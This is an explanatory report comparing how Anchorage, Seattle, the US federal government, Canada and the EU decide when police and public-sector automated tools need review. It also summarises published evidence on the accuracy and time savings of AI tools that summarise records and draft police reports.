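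The Anchorage Assembly passed the amended substitute ordinance by 11 votes to 1 on 4 November, according to *Anchorage passes surveillance rules, rejects new limits on plate reader searches* (Alaska News, 2026). Alaska News uses AI to draft its stories, with a named reporter. Hughes (2026) confirmed in the Anchorage Daily News story *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* that the ordinance passed and governs AI programs as well as drones and plate readers.

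| Subject | August draft | Version passed in November |
|---|---|---|
| New or expanded technology | Assembly approval at any price, including free trials | Assembly approval for contracts that would materially expand surveillance |
| Keeping data | Deletion within 14 days, with exceptions, fixed in city code | Police must have a written policy, and the 14-day limit stays there |
| Detailed rules | Mostly in city code | Mostly in police policy, which the chief can change after telling the Assembly |
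| Annual report by 1 June | Long, with certification that unused features remain off | Counts of plate-reader hits, related arrests and investigations |

The adopted rule therefore keeps the draft's idea of material expansion but applies it to contracts. The clauses on bundled capabilities and vendor-initiated changes probably did not survive. Members worked from the mayor's text, which was not based on the August draft, and the debates on both nights were mostly about warrants, suspension and how long to keep data. The annual counts that Alaska News described also leave out disabled features, which the bundled-capability clause would have required. An Anchorage official should check that the two clauses are in the city code before relying on either.

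If the rule covers only acquisition, it has a large gap. The Axon contract runs for five years. If Axon adds a feature to the crime centre's software in 2028 at no charge, the police may have no new contract to bring to the Assembly. The feature could expand surveillance as much as a million-dollar purchase would, without requiring approval. The sponsors foresaw this problem, so their draft covered activation as well as acquisition.

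The duty to tell the Assembly about policy changes fills part of the gap. Police policy currently prohibits predictive analytics in the crime centre. If Axon delivered a crime forecast, the chief would have to notify the Assembly and then change that policy before officers there could use it. The Assembly would have no vote on the change, but members could hold a hearing or write a prohibition into the code. The duty wouldn't cover a new feature that no existing policy restricts, because the chief would have no policy change to report.

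Some members thought the Assembly had not settled the question. Kameron Perez-Verdia, who had argued for a higher bar on suspending tools, proposed a yearlong committee to study which rules on police technology belong in city code, which in police policy, and which can be left to everyday practice. The committee could make recommendations but not rules, according to Alaska News' *Perez-Verdia proposes a police committee he'd chair as surveillance rules return* (2026). For bundled features, it would be reasonable to put the duty to seek approval in the code and the list of examples in a policy the police can update.

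### Screening every request in Seattle

An agency can also ask staff to submit every new technology for a short screening, and let a trained reviewer decide which ones need a fuller review. Seattle does something similar. Before anyone writes a surveillance impact report, the city has to determine whether the technology counts as surveillance technology. If it does, the municipal code requires the city council to approve a report for its use, according to the City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation*, which approves the police department's use of closed-circuit cameras.

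Screening seems practical, and departments do ask for reviews. The city handled 74 requests in the first quarter of 2026 and 105 in the second, and few needed a full report. Even the busier quarter brought only about eight requests a week, which a small team could manage if most took an hour or two.

Nobody can tell from these figures whether the reviewers made the right decisions. The share of full reports could be low because most requests concern harmless software, because the legal definition of surveillance is narrow, or because the reviewers are lenient. To find out which, someone outside the team would have to re-examine a sample of the requests it cleared. The 42 per cent rise between the quarters is also ambiguous, since departments may have bought more technology or become better at reporting it.

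The counts also leave out features that nobody submitted. An auditor could estimate how many there are by checking how many of the new features in a supplier's release notes for the past year appear among the requests. If the supplier had added 30 and the departments had submitted two, the city would know that its screening had a problem.

The screening is also limited to surveillance. Corti's live prompts, for example, are not surveillance in the ordinary sense, so a reviewer could correctly decide that they need no surveillance impact report without learning anything about whether they are safe.

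### The three invented features under each test

The invented city's three features come at no extra charge. The table shows what would happen to them under each rule. The platform is assumed to count as surveillance technology because it stores callers' voices and locations. A city lawyer could dispute this, and if the lawyer won, the ACLU's test would cover none of the three.

| Test | Call summaries | Crime forecast | Automatic dispatch |
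|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $50,000 or more | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| New product | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| New purpose or manner of use (ACLU) | Arguable | Caught | Caught |
| Anchorage's August draft | Arguable | Arguable | Probably missed |
| Anchorage's adopted rule on contracts | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | Caught as a new use of AI | Caught as a new use of AI | Missed |

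The ACLU's test applies most clearly to the forecast, because the police collected incident reports to investigate crimes and would now use them to place patrols. Automatic dispatch has the same purpose as before, but it sends cars in a new manner, without a dispatcher's confirmation. The summaries are harder to classify, because officers have always received a short account of the call and the only change is that software now writes it.

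Whether Anchorage's August draft requires approval for the summaries and the forecast depends on the words "other automated analysis". Read literally, they cover both. But nearly all the features listed before them concern cameras and live monitoring, and courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the earlier items. A police department that wanted the forecast could reasonably argue that the clause did not apply.

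The federal memorandum does not cover automatic dispatch because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A city that copied this definition would review software that writes a few lines of text, but not software that sends armed officers to a door. The summaries and the forecast would count as new uses of AI. A later change, such as the supplier adding suggested patrols to the forecast map, could count as a "significant modification".

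None of these tests is certain to cover all three features, so the city writes its own. A feature needs documented approval if it recommends or takes an action, puts records to a new use, gives anyone new access to data, or produces output that staff will rely on in place of the original record. This applies regardless of the feature's price, whether it is AI, or who switched it on. Automatic dispatch meets the first condition and the forecast meets the second. The summaries meet the last, because a responding officer will read them instead of listening to the call.

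This rule takes more judgement than a price threshold, and an official who wants a feature can describe it so that the answer to every question is no. The city therefore requires the platform's administrator to write a one-line reason for each feature that does not need approval, and a colleague from another department checks some of those reasons every quarter. Writing the reasons for this update takes the administrator an afternoon. Most of the remaining changes are new screen layouts and corrected error messages, which go live without approval.

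## Matching the level of review to the possible harm

The invented city now has three features that need documented approval, and it must decide how thoroughly to examine each. The US federal government, Canada's federal government and the European Union have each written a method for sorting automated tools by the harm they could do. None is binding on a city police department in the United States, but the city can borrow from any of them. The methods classify the three features very differently.

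### The US "principal basis" test

The Office of Management and Budget sorts federal uses of AI into two classes, high-impact and everything else. A use is high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The interests listed in the office's memorandum include privacy, health, and access to housing, jobs and government services. An agency applies the test to a single function, such as a crime forecast, rather than to the whole platform that contains it.

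The memorandum does not define "a principal basis", but the "a" suggests that a decision can have several, so an official can't avoid the test by pointing out that staff also consult other information. A supervisor in the invented city might look at the forecast map, the previous night's reports and the staff roster before placing patrols. If the patrols nearly always go to the areas the map ranks highest, the map is a principal basis for placing them.

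A high-impact use remains high-impact even with human oversight. If the memorandum had applied to Seattle, the fire department could have kept the live prompts out of the high-impact class only by showing that dispatchers did not mainly rely on them when transferring callers to the nurse line.

Because this test takes judgement, the memorandum adds a list of 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One includes the safety-critical functions of emergency services. Another covers law enforcement, including the "forecast of crime", risk assessments about individuals and the tracking of vehicles over time. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a senior post that every federal agency must fill. The chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time, and the agency must normally publish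 a summary of each such determination and its justification.

The list has a drafting problem because its opening sentence applies the presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is the point an official would want to dispute. Read literally, this would let an official decide that the forecast map is not a principal basis, conclude that the presumption does not apply, and write nothing down. The better reading is that any use in a listed category needs a written explanation before it can leave the high-impact class. Elsewhere the memorandum describes the categories as "automatically presumed" to be high-impact, and the duty to explain in writing would achieve little if officials could skip it so easily.

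For a high-impact use, the agency must test the tool before deployment, write an impact assessment, train the people who operate it and monitor its performance. People affected by its decisions must have access to human review where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the function unless an exception for pilots or a waiver applies. None of these minimum requirements applies to a use that falls just short of high-impact, because the memorandum has no middle category for tools that deserve some testing but not all the safeguards.

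### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government sorts tools into four classes using a scored questionnaire. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The points for the risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the points for the risk-reduction answers add up to a mitigation score of at most 77.

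Suppose the invented city completes the questionnaire for its crime forecast. The maximums in this table are Canada's, and the scores in the last column are invented.

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Maximum | Crime forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, effects on disadvantaged groups | 22 | 14 |
| System | What it can do, who built and configured it | 17 | 9 |
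| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it changes with use | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it supports | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether staff can reverse them | 52 | 27 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, checks for bias | 55 | 33 |
| Raw impact score | | 169 | 96 |

The forecast's raw score is 96 out of 169, or 57 per cent. The city then adds up its mitigation points, which it earns for measures such as consulting people, checking data quality, keeping an audit trail and protecting privacy. It deducts 15 per cent from the raw score if it has at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

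Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the city needs 62 points for safeguards. With 61, the forecast stays at 57 per cent, which is Level III. One more point reduces its score to 96 × 0.85 = 81.6, or 48 per cent of the maximum, which is Level II. The same could happen to any project with a raw score between about 86 and 99.

The next table shows the requirements that depend on that one point. They come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the policy that the questionnaire supports.

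| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
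| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Plan for when the system is unavailable | None | None | Required | Required |

Levels III and IV also need more senior approval. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials. A department should therefore check the current requirements before relying on this table.

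Giving credit for safeguards is reasonable, since a well-monitored forecast is less dangerous than an unmonitored one. But the deduction is all or nothing. The city could earn its 62nd point by consulting one more group, and the rules would then no longer require a person to make the final decision. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would avoid this, though the arithmetic would be slightly harder.

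The questionnaire can also understate risk, because a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious only for questions about safeguards, where the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. If the forecast's supplier refused to explain how the software worked, and the unanswered questions would have added 12 points, the raw score would fall from 96 to 84. That is just under 50 per cent, so the forecast would drop to Level II without any safeguards.

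Adding up points can also hide a severe harm behind many harmless answers. The questions about data carry more points than the questions about impact. A feature that received every available point for both impact and decision, and none for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36 per cent. That would place it at Level II, where software may make the final decision. No real project would have such lopsided answers, but automatic dispatch comes fairly close, because it needs only a few locations and simple arithmetic and a mistake could kill someone.

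### What Canada's directive covers

A Canadian department has to complete the questionnaire only if its tool makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as granting a permit, deciding whether someone may enter the country, and launching an investigation into a person's conduct.

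Within that limit, the directive covers even simple software that follows rules written by people, as long as the software assists or replaces human judgement. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score, a recommendation or a summary. It also covers small pilots if their outputs affect real people. The guide excludes calculations based on published formulas, and rules that a law defines so fully that applying them requires no judgement, such as a minimum age of 18.

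Police dispatch fits poorly into this scheme because sending a car to a burglary does not usually settle anyone's legal rights, though it matters a great deal to the caller. The guide encourages departments to follow the directive voluntarily for tools outside its scope, and the invented city in effect did this when it scored the forecast.

### The EU's categories and exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by intended purpose, as the supplier describes it in the instructions, contract terms and marketing. A supplier first has to check whether its product meets the Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The supplier then looks for the product's purpose in Annex III, a list of high-risk uses.

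Annex III includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, and AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical help or decides the order in which they go. Its law enforcement entries concern people rather than places. They include AI that assesses someone's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one, and AI that profiles people during an investigation. A separate article bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. A map that ranks neighbourhoods by expected burglaries probably falls outside both the ban and the list, unless the software builds it from assessments of individuals.

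A product with a listed purpose can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of four limited jobs:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment
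- prepare material for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the product on the market and show that document to the authorities on request. This document resembles the written explanation in US federal policy, except that the supplier writes it instead of the agency.

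The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explained that a 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. National Law Review listed law enforcement among those uses. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A European police force that buys dispatch software now will probably still be using it when the duties begin, so it would be wise to ask the supplier for a classification before signing.

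Another difficulty is that a supplier of software with many possible uses may leave the risky ones out of its description. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that draft guidance on the Act would require suppliers of multi-purpose AI to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts, or else meet the high-risk requirements. The maker of an office package could plausibly exclude such uses for its summary button, and an agency that then used the button for a high-risk purpose could take on the supplier's duties under the Act. The maker of a police dispatch platform could not plausibly exclude its use for emergency calls.

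### The three invented features compared

This table shows how each scheme would probably treat the features if it applied to the city.

| Feature | US memorandum | Canada's directive | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call summaries | Presumed high-impact | Probably outside | Arguable, and perhaps exempt as preparatory |
| Crime forecast | Presumed high-impact | Probably outside, but Level II or III if scored voluntarily | Probably not high-risk |
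| Automatic dispatch | Outside, because it is not AI | Probably outside | Outside, because it is not AI |

The schemes disagree about the call summaries because the US test depends on how officers use them at the scene, while EU law starts from the task the software performs. If the software leaves out a caller's remark about a gun, the officers may walk in unprepared, so under the US test the summary is part of a safety-critical function. Under EU law, a summary that merely shortens the call may not "classify" it, and if it does, the supplier can argue that it only prepares material for a dispatcher. That argument would fail if the software also assigned each call a priority. It would also fail if the software added a line about how likely the caller was to be violent, because that would be profiling.

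Canada's directive would certainly cover the same summariser if an officer used it to decide a benefit claim. In a dispatch room, the summariser probably doesn't support an administrative decision, in which case the directive doesn't require anyone to assess how much harm a bad summary could do.

The crime forecast is high-impact in the United States because crime forecasts are on a list of high-impact uses. EU law focuses much more on software that judges individuals, with good reason, since a false prediction about a named person can lead directly to a search or an arrest. But when a forecast ranks a neighbourhood high every night, police may stop its residents far more often than people elsewhere, although the software has never assessed any of them by name.

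Automatic dispatch probably falls outside all three schemes. US policy and EU law both list emergency services among the uses of most concern, but neither counts a program that picks the nearest car as AI. Canada's directive does cover simple programs, and this one replaces a dispatcher's judgement, but the directive applies only to administrative decisions, and an order to send a car is probably not one. A lawyer could argue that callers have an interest in getting help that the directive ought to protect, and under the guide, departments should consult their lawyers in doubtful cases.

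This gap gives suppliers a perverse incentive to keep their software crude. If the supplier used machine learning to predict travel times from past traffic, the feature would probably get officers to calls faster and would account for the river with no bridge. It would also count as AI, so it would probably be high-impact in the United States and high-risk in Europe. The cruder version would avoid both reviews. A city that copies any of these schemes should therefore extend it to software that is not AI, as the invented city's approval rule already does, and to operational decisions as well as legal ones.

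### When a project's sponsor scores it

In all three schemes, someone with an interest in the result makes the first judgement. A US agency official decides whether to dispute a presumption, a Canadian department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a European supplier classifies its own product. The people who want a tool have usually spent months on it, and a higher class means more work and delay.

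PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows how this can affect the answers. PSPC, the Canadian department that handles pay for many federal employees, wanted an AI assistant to help its staff clear a backlog of pay cases. The team acknowledged some risks, accepting points for working in an area of intense public scrutiny and for serving particularly vulnerable people. But it answered that the tool would have little to no effect on anyone's economic interests, which is strange for software that advises on what people are paid.

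The team explained several of its low scores by saying that the tool used synthetic (invented) data. But in the questions about data, the team answered that the system would use personal information in decisions that directly affected the people concerned. These answers describe different uses. The team also rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, citing the job satisfaction of the staff who process pay, but did not discuss the stress of employees whose pay was wrong.

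None of this proves bad faith, and in this case it probably made no difference to the level. PSPC's raw score was 54, and an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* set the maximum at 126. PSPC's mitigation score was 37 out of 46, the lowest whole number that earns the 15 per cent deduction. The deduction lowered the score from 43 to 37 per cent of the maximum, both well inside Level II. The project would have reached Level III only if several answers had changed substantially. It was also still at the design stage, and Canada requires a second assessment before a system goes live.

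The advantage of self-scoring is that the people running a programme know how staff will use the tool. A central reviewer who had read only the supplier's brochure would not know that officers in the invented city read the call summary in a moving car. The sponsor should therefore supply the facts, but that is not a reason for the sponsor to also decide how much those facts matter.

Canada's main response is to publish the answers. Anyone can read PSPC's assessment, see the points for each answer and notice the contradiction about synthetic data. Publication helps only if someone reads the assessment. In a 2022 consultation, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for better assessments and stronger oversight, so publication alone had evidently not satisfied them. The government has since added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts. The officials in charge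 of the assessment tool call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

Independent review is a stronger safeguard, but it often comes too late to correct a project's assigned level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that expert review is required only from Level II upwards. A team that scores its own project at Level I can therefore skip the experts who might have placed it in Level II. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, one model for managing a workload of benefit claims had a raw score of 30, which put it at Level I. That may well be the right level, but the rules did not require an outside expert to check. The department also chooses its own reviewers, and under the 2023 directive it may hire a private contractor.

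US policy has the same weakness. Every impact assessment for a high-impact use must go to a reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the tool. The official who accepts the remaining risk must receive the reviewer's comments before signing. But an agency writes no such assessment for a tool it has classed as ordinary. The easiest remedy is to have someone outside the project re-score a random sample of the tools in the lowest class. If the second score is often higher, the agency knows that sponsors are scoring their own projects too low.

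A presumptive list helps earlier in the process, because a listed tool is in the high class by default and its sponsor has to argue for moving it out. It also protects against the arithmetic problem in Canada's questionnaire, since low scores for data cannot offset the fact that the tool dispatches police. But lists go out of date, and they cover harmless uses along with dangerous ones. For example, a list that includes crime forecasts would cover a program that predicts next year's bicycle thefts so that a city can order enough report forms. A short written rebuttal from the sponsor is enough to deal with that case.

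### When a summary settles the decision

Whether a summary is only "preparatory" depends on whether staff look at the evidence before they decide. Veterans Affairs Canada uses an AI tool to summarise the medical and service records that come with applications for disability benefits. The department says that the tool does not make decisions and that an employee always reviews the file. It also says that the employee can approve a claim without a full manual review of the documents if the summary is enough to support a favourable decision. Otherwise, the employee must read the entire file before finalising the decision.

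For approvals, the summary can be the main basis of the decision. It would be hard to call the summary merely preparatory when nobody has to read most of the documents behind it. Canada's directive handles this well because it covers summaries that officers see while deciding, whatever the department calls them. Veterans Affairs Canada published its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) for the tool in February.

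The department's procedure is nonetheless a sensible response to the risk. If the summary leaves out evidence in the veteran's favour, the claim is more likely to go to a full review, where an employee can find it. If the summary makes a weak claim look strong, the government may pay a benefit it does not owe, which is usually less harmful than refusing a disabled veteran. Veterans could still be approved for too little. If the amount depended on how severe a condition was, and the summary understated the severity, an employee might approve the claim without opening the record that showed the mistake.

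This asymmetry is not available everywhere. In an asylum case, the equivalent safeguard would be a full reading before every refusal, because a summary that misses a reason to grant protection can do grave harm. In a dispatch room, however, both kinds of error are dangerous, and no one has time to listen to the whole recording before responding. A summary that leaves out a weapon endangers the officers, and one that invents a weapon endangers whoever opens the door.

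A reviewer can test whether a summary is "preparatory" by asking staff when they last opened the original record and checking the system's logs to see how often they do. If they rarely open it, the agency should class the summary according to the decision based on it. When the supplier classifies the product, it cannot know how often staff will open the record, which is a serious problem for the EU's exemption. This can also change over time, since staff may check every summary in the first month and almost none a year later, once they trust the tool.

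The invented city combines parts of all three schemes. It uses three classes: low, medium and high. A short list sets the minimum class for certain uses, and a questionnaire based on Canada's can raise the class but never lower it. The police department answers the questions, and a member of the city auditor's staff assigns the points. An unknown answer gets the highest score, so a supplier that will not explain its product makes the review longer.

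The list puts automatic dispatch in the high class because it sends armed officers without anyone's confirmation, and the forecast in the same class because it directs police towards particular neighbourhoods. The call summaries start in the medium class, provided the call-taker's notes stay on the screen beside them. The supplier's next update will include an option to hide those notes to save space, and if the city uses it, the summaries will move to the high class.

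## How accurate summarisation tools are and what checks they need

Published tests suggest that summarisation tools need a more careful review than they usually get. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, specialists rejected about one summary in eleven, and police officers have found made-up evidence in the output of report-writing tools. The usual review is light because summarisation tools only shorten a record that an official can still read in full. The invented city partly followed this practice when it put its call summaries in the medium class and its other two features in the high class.

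### How a language model writes a summary

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Based on the transcript, the supplier's instructions and the text it has written so far, it calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one and repeats the process. This basic process does not check that the summary includes every important fact in the transcript, or that the transcript supports every sentence in the summary. A detail that is common in similar documents can therefore end up in the summary even if nobody mentioned it.

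When the source is a recording, other software first converts the speech to text, and any mistake it makes passes into the summary. Axon's Draft One summarises body-camera audio in this way to draft police reports, although Axon sells it as report writing rather than summarisation. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested, and the software writes a narrative from these and the transcript.

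The summary is new text rather than selected quotations. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, a legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools called this the important point because the official then considers the software's wording as well as the applicant's.

### The main errors

A summary can leave out something that matters. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) examines ADA, a tool that Hertfordshire Constabulary in England used to draft witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. In one case, the statement the officer wrote gave the full date of an assault, but ADA's version placed it on "a Sunday morning".

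A draft can contain invented details. One of ADA's drafts described a man as tall, stocky and known for violence, although none of this was in the interview. A draft can also reverse what someone said. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. In the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, but in the footage she said there were no threats.

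Wrong attribution means crediting words or actions to the wrong person or source. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a police report in Heber City, Utah, which stated that an officer had turned into a frog because the body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Nobody was likely to believe that report, but a line about a gun from a crime drama might have passed as evidence.

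A summary can mislead by shifting emphasis, even if every statement in it is true. For example, a summary of an asylum interview might give three lines to the applicant's journey and half a line to the torture they fled.

A reader who has not seen the source can sometimes spot a detail the tool invented, but an omission is harder to notice because it leaves no sentence to question. If a caller mentions a gun and the summary leaves it out, the responding officer cannot tell from the summary that a gun was mentioned.

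*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that an officer who took part in an interview will not remember all of it well enough to correct the transcript, and that comparing the transcript with the audio takes a long time. Accuracy depends on the speaker's accent and emotional state, so the software may do worst when a victim is frightened or crying.

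*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) acknowledges that people leave things out too. The fair comparison for an AI summary is therefore the notes an official would otherwise have written.

### The Home Office's asylum pilot

The Home Office ran its pilot in two eight-week phases in 2024, in two units it chose because they were available. The test group had 60 officials in the first phase and 45 in the second, and the comparison group had 15 in each. Officials logged their own times for 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. The 23-minute saving was 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

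Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before officials saw it, and removed 9 per cent because of errors or missing information. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. This is reassuring about screened summaries, but it is weak evidence of how a service would perform without screening. The 23 minutes exclude the time specialists spent checking.

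Only 26 people replied to a survey after the first phase. About six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries, and fewer than half (42 per cent) thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. Some officials said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

The pilot was too small to test whether results varied among all groups of applicants. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argued that summaries are more likely to be inaccurate when the applicant's first language is not English. This seems plausible, and it would apply to many asylum interviews.

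The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. Norris said that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they read it as closely as before, it is hard to see how they could save a third of the time. The officials explained the saving by saying that the summary refreshed their memory and told them the basis of the claim, which would help someone returning to a case after several weeks. But some of them may have read the transcript less closely, which the Home Office could check in the system's logs.

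### Gender differences in care summaries

Comparing a summary with its source may not reveal bias, because each summary can look acceptable by itself. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, instead compared summaries with each other in the 2025 study *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. Rickman took a London council's care records for 617 older people and made a second version of each with the person's gender changed. Four language models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. The two versions differed only in gender, so any consistent difference between their summaries came from the model.

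Summaries by Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*. The summaries more often left out similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gave the example of an 84-year-old man with a "complex medical history" and poor mobility. When the same notes described a woman, the summary presented her as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 used gender-neutral language.

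The study measured the wording of summaries, not the care that people received. But councils base the amount of care on need, so a summary that plays down a woman's needs could plausibly reduce her support. Google replied that Gemma had since reached its third generation, which may not have the same fault. Gemma and Llama 3 both came out in 2024 and behaved quite differently, so an agency should repeat this kind of test whenever its supplier changes the model.

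### Writing time for police reports

The best evidence about time comes from a trial of Draft One. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use the tool or write reports as usual. It timed 755 reports from opening the template to submission and found no significant difference in completion time between the two groups.

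In the trial, reports written with AI took about 30 minutes less on average, but the true effect could have been anything from a saving of 107 minutes to an increase of 48. Much of this uncertainty came from a few extremely long reporting times. When the researchers excluded the longest 5 per cent, a step they had not planned in advance, the AI reports took about three minutes longer. That analysis makes a saving of more than about four minutes unlikely. Axon's publicity had quoted an officer who put the saving at 82 per cent.

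Adams and colleagues suggested that the tool saved so little time because the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers must also enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they collected, and many already use templates for common offences. Adams explained in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half the officers who used the tool still believed it had saved them time. A staff survey is therefore a poor way to find out whether such a tool saves time.

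In a free 90-day trial of Draft One in 2024, Anchorage's police similarly did not find the significant time savings they had hoped for, according to Early in *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*. Officers had to review the drafts, which used up time they had saved on writing, and add things they had seen but not said aloud.

In Hertfordshire, ADA appeared to slow the work. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird calculated that it added 18.5 minutes per incident, or roughly an hour per shift. Officers also had to keep and disclose earlier versions of each document. The comparison was not randomised, and the evaluation covered only the first version of ADA. The extra minutes may partly reflect more careful interviews. Officers with dyslexia or other writing difficulties were more enthusiastic, so the tool may have suited some staff even if it slowed the work on average.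 Hertfordshire has since stopped using it.

Some police agencies have reported large time savings. Axon (2025) published a figure from the Leon County Sheriff's Office, where the average time per report fell from 24.6 minutes to 9.46 over a 90-day trial. According to KQED, police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without. These savings may be real, but if officers choose when to use the tool, an agency may be comparing simple incidents with complicated ones. The other agencies may also have timed only the narrative, since reports in Manchester had historically averaged about 55 minutes.

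Results from medicine fall between these extremes. Adams told the ACLU that a 2026 study of software that writes doctors' notes found that the software saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. The doctors had chosen to take part, and the software did not reduce their work after hours.

### The quality of police reports

In 2024, Axon asked 24 experts to rate 120 report narratives, half of them drafted with AI, without telling the experts which ones. According to Axon, the AI drafts had better terminology and coherence and were about as complete and neutral as the others.

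An independent experiment in 2026 was less favourable. Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One, to 92 police supervisors who averaged nearly 22 years of approving reports. The supervisors could not tell which reports were written with AI, but they rated those reports lower for accuracy, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed rather than how many errors they contained. Accuracy was also the only one of six aspects of quality to show a significant difference, which is weaker evidence than if it had been the only aspect tested, although the AI reports scored lower on the other five too.

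Supervisors approved about 22 per cent of both kinds of report on first reading, even though they rated the AI reports as less complete. A supervisor's approval therefore cannot replace checking the report against the recording.

### Older results and newer tools

A widely reported trial from early 2024 is now mainly of historical interest. Amazon tested AI summaries for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator. Asia Financial's *Humans defeat AI models in document summary test* reported that a language model and ten staff summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The model scored 47 per cent and people did better on every measure, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Reviewers complained that the AI summaries missed emphasis and context, and that checking them could create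 more work than they saved. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reported that Amazon warned other models might perform differently, and that the regulator expected later ones to improve.

Newer tools are designed to prevent several of these errors. *OmniEye* (2026) describes a system for body-camera recordings that analyses the video as well as the audio. The system gives each speaker the same label throughout the recording, which should reduce wrong attribution. An optional second pass compares each section of the draft transcript with the audio, forbids invented dialogue and marks unclear words as inaudible. The final report cites the passages it relies on.

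These measures protect better against invented details than against omissions. *OmniEye* builds its reports from the parts of a recording that it classes as critical, so it may leave out an event that it fails to recognise as such. The citations help an officer check what is in the report but do not show what is missing.

Current language models are much more capable than those in the 2024 pilots, so the pilots' error rates probably overstate how often today's tools make mistakes. But in October 2026 the Australian test of Draft One, which hundreds of US police departments use, found a reversed statement. An agency needs to use its own records to measure the error rate of the version it is about to activate.

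### What checking costs

Suppose a summary saves *m* minutes per record, and staff check a share *s* of the summaries against the source at *c* minutes each. The average net saving per record is

*m* − *s* × *c*

The agency breaks even when *s* equals *m* divided by *c*. If it checks a larger share than that, the checks take more time than the tool saves.

Based on the asylum pilot, the saving *m* is 23 minutes and *c* is 72 minutes, assuming a full check takes about as long as reviewing a transcript without a summary. The table compares this with an assumed 15-minute check in which each sentence of the summary links to the relevant passage of the transcript.

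| Share of summaries checked | Net saving with a 72-minute check | Net saving with a 15-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 10% | 15.8 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
| 32% | About zero | 18.2 minutes |
| 100% | Loss of 49 minutes | 8 minutes |

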